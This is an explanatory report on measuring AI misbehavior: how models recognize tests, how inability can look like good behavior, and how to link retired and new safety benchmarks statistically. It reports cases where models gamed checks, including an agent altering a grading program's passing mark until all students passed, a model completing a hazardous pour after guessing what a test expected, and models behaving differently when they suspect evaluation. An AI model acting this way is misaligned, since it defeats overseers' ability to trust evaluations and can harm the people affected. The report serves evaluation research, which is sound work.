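Newer models seem to recognize tests more often than older ones. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. It showed twelve models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked a set of questions about where each transcript came from. It scored the answers with *AUROC*, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. In each family of closed models, the newest one scored highest. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's. The Anthropic comparison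 runs from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to the larger Claude Opus 4.6, so size may explain part of the gain.

A model can recognize tests often enough to undermine a whole evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Apollo Research's tests of Claude 4.6, in which the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

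How suspecting a test affects behavior is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and in 6% of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. That gap doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because an obvious hazard may make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

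Suspecting a test can also lead a model to misbehave. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that the scene was a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behavior. It then guessed that it was probably expected to complete the task, and carried out a hazardous pour. A model might also take a forbidden action because it believes its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

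The usual remedy is to report how often each model mentions a test, and to give the misbehavior rate separately for runs with and without such remarks. A rough calculation can show how much recognition it would take to explain an apparent improvement. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, that the old model never recognized one, and that nothing else changed. The share of runs that the new model would have to recognize is

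a = 1 − r_new / r_old

where r_new and r_old are the two misbehavior rates. For the Gemini Pro models in ODCV-Bench, a is 1 − 43.8/55.6, or about 21%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized a fifth of the scenarios, its lower rate might not reflect any improvement. The rises for Grok and GPT are harder to explain this way, because recognition would have to make those models behave worse.

Reported recognition rates are seriously limited because they count only cases where a model writes that it suspects a test, and many older models don't write out their reasoning at all. Li and colleagues note that such models mention tests less than 1% of the time but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested. Part of a rise in the rate could therefore come from newer models showing more of their reasoning. Some newer models show too little of it, so *SayDo* draws no firm conclusion about the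 GPT models.

Asking models directly avoids this gap, but the choice of questions affects the score. Earlier researchers had chosen a fixed set of five questions because it worked well for GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that this set underestimated some other models by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model, which estimates its ability better but means that different models answer different questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open-weight models and found that the results were barely correlated, so a report should name the one it used.

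### Misbehavior that older models couldn't carry out

ODCV-Bench shows how inability can look like good behavior, though it compares a small model with a large one rather than an old model with a new one. An agent had to grade student work under a fixed policy, with a target pass rate of 85%. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, ran the grading program, got a pass rate of 71%, and stopped. The larger gpt-oss-120b read the program's code, found that it could change the passing mark, and tried different values until every student passed. The smaller model never looked at the code, so we don't know whether it would have changed the passing mark had it found that it could.

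Across all 80 runs, the larger gpt-oss model misbehaved in 10 cases where the smaller one didn't, and the reverse happened in 4. Greater ability doesn't always increase misbehavior. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 13 cases where the smaller one misbehaved, and worse in only 1. In one of those 13 cases, the smaller model left out an abdominal scan to meet a cost target, while the larger one recognized a possible surgical emergency and ordered the scan.

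A misbehavior rate alone may also fail to distinguish careful models from clumsy ones. Llama 4 Maverick's misbehavior rate of 16.2% on ODCV-Bench was lower than GPT-5.5's 21.2%, but its average severity was more than twice as high. The published averages imply that Llama's runs not counted as misbehavior scored at least 1 on average, in the range for negligence or an abandoned plan to cheat, while GPT-5.5's scored almost 0. Under the scoring rules, an agent that deliberates at length about cheating but never finishes the task also falls below the threshold for misbehavior. A more capable successor with the same inclination might finish the task and so have a higher rate.

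Incoherent answers are harder still to grade. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that safety verdicts became unreliable when further training had left a model's answers incoherent. Scores for harmfulness and compliance could even move in opposite directions.

Testers can handle the problem by recording how far each run got. The table gives invented results for 100 cases.

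| Outcome | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the misbehavior | 10 | 20 |
| Tried and failed | 20 | 5 |
| Never got far enough to have the choice | 30 | 5 |
| Had the choice and declined | 40 | 70 |

Completed misbehavior doubled, from 10 cases to 20, while attempts fell from 30 to 25. Among the cases where the model had a choice, the share with an attempt fell from 43% to 26%. The new model is less inclined to misbehave but does more damage, so reporting only one of these figures would mislead readers. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model should look first at completions, and someone studying how training affects behavior should look at attempts, as Kowal and colleagues do in their persuasion test.

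The last two rows are hard to tell apart when a model did nothing wrong and wrote little about its reasons, because the grader can't easily see whether it declined the shortcut or missed it. A control task can help. In the grading example, testers could tell the old model that the school had lowered the passing mark and ask it to rerun the program with the new mark. If the model can't do this with permission, its good behavior in the original scenario is weak evidence about its inclinations.

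Testers could then compare the models only on scenarios where both pass the control. This leaves out the harder scenarios, where a capable new model may misbehave most, so testers would still need to report results for the full set. They would also need access to the old model to run the new control task on it.

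## Linking an old test to its replacement

Linking lets testers estimate what a retired model would have scored on a new test if another model took both tests or the tests share some prompts. The reliability of the estimate depends on this overlap. METR had a large overlap when it replaced its test suite.

### METR's change of suite

METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon measures ability rather than misbehavior, but METR faced the same problem as anyone who replaces a misbehavior test. It had a trend going back to 2019, and its tasks were becoming too easy.

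In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, which left 102 exactly as they were. It also moved to new testing software. It then estimated 14 of its 33 earlier models again, including these seven:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
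| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's old suite to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one. If it had been the only model to take both suites, a tester might have raised every older figure by 11% and put the November version of GPT-4 at 9.4 minutes, whereas METR measured 3.6 minutes. The margins of error are wide, so some of these changes are noise, but they shortened the doubling time of horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

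METR did not rerun the other 19 models. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Some models, which METR doesn't name, were no longer publicly available, and others had been far behind the best models when they came out. METR used the old software to run an early GPT-4 snapshot, `gpt-4-32k-0314`, and o1-preview on the new tasks before those two models were deprecated.

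For its long-term trend, METR combined the old time-horizon figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new figures for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but that is weak evidence that the old and new figures can be combined. Both GPT-4 versions had horizons at least a third shorter on the new suite, and GPT-3.5's might have been shorter by as much.

METR also separated the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. With both the new software and the new tasks, it was 320. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old software, so a tester who changed the software and the tasks at once could have wrongly attributed part of the drop to harder tasks.

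A mistake in the analysis caused another shift. In March, METR (2026) explained that a penalty term had made its fitted curves too shallow. Removing the term lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. METR could correct every model's horizon from stored results, without rerunning the models. Comparing a January figure for one model with an April figure for another mixes two analyses.

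METR measures tasks in both suites by human working time, but misbehavior tests have no such shared unit. Even human working time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. The horizons of both GPT-4 versions fall in this range, which may be why they moved so much, since a small change in success rate there corresponds to a large change in task length.

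The new suite soon became too easy as well. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Testers may therefore need to link an old suite to a new one every year.

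### The Rasch model

Without a shared unit like human working time, testers need another way to convert scores. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives each model a propensity to misbehave, θ, and each prompt a resistance, b. If r is the probability that the model misbehaves on the prompt, then

ln[r / (1 − r)] = θ − b

The left side is the *log-odds* of misbehavior. It is 0 at a rate of 50%, −0.85 at 30% and −4.60 at 1%.

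Suppose model B misbehaves on 4 of 400 old prompts (1%) and on 30% of the new test. Model C has taken only the new test, where it misbehaves 20% of the time. For simplicity, treat all the prompts within a test as equally resistant. C's rate on the old test then takes three steps to estimate:

1. On the new test, B's log-odds are −0.85 and C's are −1.39. The prompts are the same, so their resistance cancels out, and C's propensity is 0.54 lower than B's.
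2. On the old test, B's log-odds are −4.60. C's should be 0.54 lower, or about −5.13.
3. Log-odds of −5.13 correspond to a rate of about 0.6%.

When rates are low, the Rasch model's assumption is almost the same as assuming that the ratio between the two AI models' rates stays constant. The methods differ more at higher rates. In the earlier table of three models and two tests, C's estimated rate on the old test is 10% if we assume a constant ratio, 5% if we assume a constant percentage-point difference, and 9.3% if we use the Rasch model.

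The estimate of 0.6% depends heavily on B's four failures. If B had failed 2 of the 400 old prompts instead of 4, C's estimated rate would be about 0.3%. With no failures, B's log-odds would be undefined and there would be no estimate. Four failures in 400 are compatible with a true rate for B of about 0.3% to 2.5%, which puts C's rate between 0.2% and 1.5%. If the new test also has 400 prompts, about 90% of the statistical uncertainty in C's estimate comes from B's result on the old test, so adding prompts to the new test would barely reduce it.

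For a rate r measured on n independent prompts, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

s = 1 / √[n r (1 − r)]

This is 0.50 for B on the old test, but only 0.125 for an older model that misbehaves on 20% of the same 400 prompts. An older model that misbehaves often can therefore be a much better link between the tests than a recent one that rarely does. Once a test is saturated, the newest models provide almost no information about how it relates to its replacement.

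### Linking through shared prompts

Two tests can also share prompts instead of models. Suppose a retired model, A, took only the old test and C took only the new one, but the same 50 prompts appear in both. A misbehaved on 15 of them (30%) and C on 5 (10%), so A's log-odds of misbehaving are 1.35 higher. If C's rate on the whole new test is 20%, the Rasch model estimates that A's rate on it would be about 49%.

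Fifty shared prompts are too few for a precise answer, because the uncertainty from them alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 74%. The tester also needs A's result on each shared prompt, because A's overall score doesn't show how it did on those 50. The harness and grader must also match, or someone has to regrade A's saved answers.

If C has trained on the shared prompts and learned to refuse them, the gap between A and C will be too large, and the estimate will make A look worse than it was. So this method works best with prompts the tester has kept private.

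### Records for each prompt

Results for each prompt also matter when a shared model links the two tests, because tests on which that model has the same average can give different results for another model. Suppose B's failures all come from four old prompts on which it misbehaves 95% of the time, and it never misbehaves on the other 396. C's lower propensity would reduce the rate on those four prompts only to about 92%, so its rate on the whole test would be 0.9% instead of 0.6%. Readers can't distinguish the two cases if a report gives only B's average of 1%.

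Stanford's AIMS lab has published such records for two safety tests, each with grades for 81 models. *SimpleSafetyTests* consists of 100 bluntly harmful requests. *XSTest* consists of 450 prompts, some unsafe and others harmless but dangerous-sounding. The grades for both come from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard of five safety tests, and the lab marks both tests as saturated.

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues list the 24 models that were on the leaderboard when it began in November 2024. These include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers no longer serve, and open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. A researcher with a new test could run it on the open-weight models, use their scores on the old test to link the two, and estimate where GPT-4 Turbo would fall on the new test without running that model again.

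SimpleSafetyTests would be a poor choice for linking an old test to its replacement. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send money, and refused every other request in the test. Any link through either model would rest on that one email. HarmBench, another of the five tests, gives a wider range of scores for comparing models. In 2024, its safety scores ranged from 0.98 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.45 for Mixtral 8x7B.

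The loss of a grader also makes it harder to link the tests. HELM Safety originally averaged the grades of Llama 3.1 405B and the first GPT-4o snapshot, which OpenAI shut down in October 2026. Researchers can store and run the Llama grader, but to grade a new test on the same basis as the old one, they would have to regrade the old answers with Llama alone. The records for SimpleSafetyTests also include intermediate grades, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for misbehavior before fitting a Rasch model.

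Stanford AIMS has already fitted a Rasch model to XSTest, holding back a fifth of the grades to check the predictions. About 90% of the time, the Rasch model gave a correct held-back answer a higher probability of being correct than an incorrect one. This is only limited reassurance, because knowing which prompts are hard may be enough to make many of these predictions. XSTest also counts both harmful help and needless refusal as errors, so a researcher interested in misbehavior should fit the unsafe prompts separately.

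### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a related method to 179 models and 38 tests of ability. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They assumed that the score of model m on test t is

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Adding the same number to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

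The method needs tests to have enough models in common. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer tests, though their results changed little when they varied this cutoff. On tests with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average.

The same approach could work for misbehavior rates, and the slope shows why one shared model isn't enough. If two tests have different slopes, a model's log-odds on the old test are a straight-line function of its log-odds on the new one:

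ln[r_old / (1 − r_old)] = k × ln[r_new / (1 − r_new)] + d

The Rasch model sets k to 1, so one shared model is enough to find d. Without that assumption, testers need two shared models to find k and d, and a third to check that the line fits. Suppose an older model in the earlier example scored 10% on the old test and 60% on the new one. The line through that model and B has a slope of 1.9, and C's estimated rate on the old test falls from 0.6% to about 0.4%.

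Ho and colleagues' method is less reliable at the ends of the scale, where scores barely change as models improve. They think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have scored well on them yet. A saturated misbehavior test has the same problem at the other end. Ho and colleagues also used average scores, because per-question results aren't published for many tests. As a result, splitting a test into two similar halves would double its influence on the results.

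### One propensity or several

These methods assume that both tests measure the same propensity. Results in *HELM Safety* can test this assumption. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models HarmBench's harmful requests, both as written and with machine-generated text added to defeat refusals. Under the Rasch model, the added text would raise every model's log-odds of misbehavior by about the same amount. If we treat one minus each safety score as a misbehavior rate, the increase in log-odds ranges from 0.4 for Llama 3 8B to 2.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

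Suppose OpenAI had retired GPT-4 Turbo before anyone tested it with the added text. Its rate on the plain requests was 10%. The table shows what different links would have predicted.

| Shared models used | Predicted rate with added text |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% |
| Average of the other eight models | 25% |
| Measured result | 40% |

Claude 3 Haiku gives a very accurate prediction, but nobody could have known in advance to use it. Even averaging eight models gives a prediction that is 15 points too low. Both tests were based on the same harmful requests, so a link between tests of different behavior could be much less accurate.

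Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for shared propensities across eight safety tests. They used 134 models that had complete results on all eight. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. They gave the three factors names based on which tests went together:

| Factor | Tests | Method of grading |
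|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained graders |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both contain requests for harmful help, and models' results on them had a correlation of 0.89, so linking them is reasonable. Models that did better on HarmBench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

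A test's stated purpose doesn't reliably show which other tests it can be linked to. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer were both designed to measure refusal of harmful requests, yet neither is in the same group as HarmBench. Grading may partly explain this, since AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight tests graded by matching phrases, and they form their own group.

The eight tests also don't cover agents that deceive users or break rules to reach a target. A model can improve on refusals while misbehaving more under pressure to perform, and linking a refusal test to a test of agents would probably hide that difference.

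Individual prompts cause trouble too. The Rasch model assumes that every prompt separates well-behaved models from badly behaved ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected this for all eight tests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, likewise chose a model that gives each prompt its own sharpness, a:

ln[r / (1 − r)] = a(θ − b)

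Estimating a separate sharpness for each prompt is more realistic but needs far more data. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted such a model to two halves of their sample without extra constraints, the 25 AdvBench prompts that were sharpest in one half kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness in the other. Adding constraints raised this to 68%. A team with only five shared models can't make these estimates, so it is better to use a simple link and measure how badly it fails.

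Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that the estimated values for a prompt apply only to the models in the sample. A prompt that led most 2024 models to misbehave may have no effect on a 2027 model trained on similar prompts. More complex statistics don't overcome saturation either. On a test of 1,000 prompts, their method estimated a gap of almost five units of propensity between two models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999. The higher score corresponds to a single failure, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

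### The overlap rule

Before dropping an old test, testers should run both tests on several models, some of them old. In practice, this means:

1. **Choose at least five shared models from more than one developer.** Two determine the line between the tests, and the others show how well it fits. Five is a practical minimum, not an established standard.
2. **Include models that still fail the old test often.** They should misbehave in at least 5% to 10% of cases on it, and their rates should be spread out. These will usually be older models.
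3. **Include open-weight models and closed models close to retirement.** Testers can run a stored open-weight model again when the next test arrives. A closed model may not get another chance, which is why METR tested o1-preview when it did.
4. **Run both tests at about the same time, with the same settings and grader.** Save the answer and grade for every prompt.
5. **Predict each shared model's old score from the others.** Leave one model out, fit the link to the rest, and compare the prediction with the real result. Publish the errors.

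The fifth step, checking the link against a known result, is the most important because a link can look convincing and still be wrong. AIR-BENCH Live ran the same models on both its old and new prompts, so its data allow such a check. GPT-4o's score barely changed, so a tester who relied on it alone would have expected DeepSeek V3.2 to do much better on the new prompts than it did.

If testers reuse a shared model's old results instead of rerunning the old test, they should confirm that the service still provides the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this by resending 500 prompts to 16 model services and comparing the new answers with stored ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method can show that a model still behaves as it did, but not that its weights are unchanged.

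Short versions of a test can reduce the amount of testing needed for the overlap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen prompts could estimate refusal strictness more accurately than 25 random ones. A team could give the full old test to five models and a short version to twenty more. It should use the full version for the main link, because prompts that distinguish today's models well may not distinguish later ones.

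If the left-out models' actual scores are close to the predicted ones, testers can extend the old series with estimated values, labeled as estimates and given with margins of error. If the prediction errors are as large as the change being measured, or the shared models rank very differently on the two tests, testers should start a new series. They can also keep running a small part of the old test alongside it.
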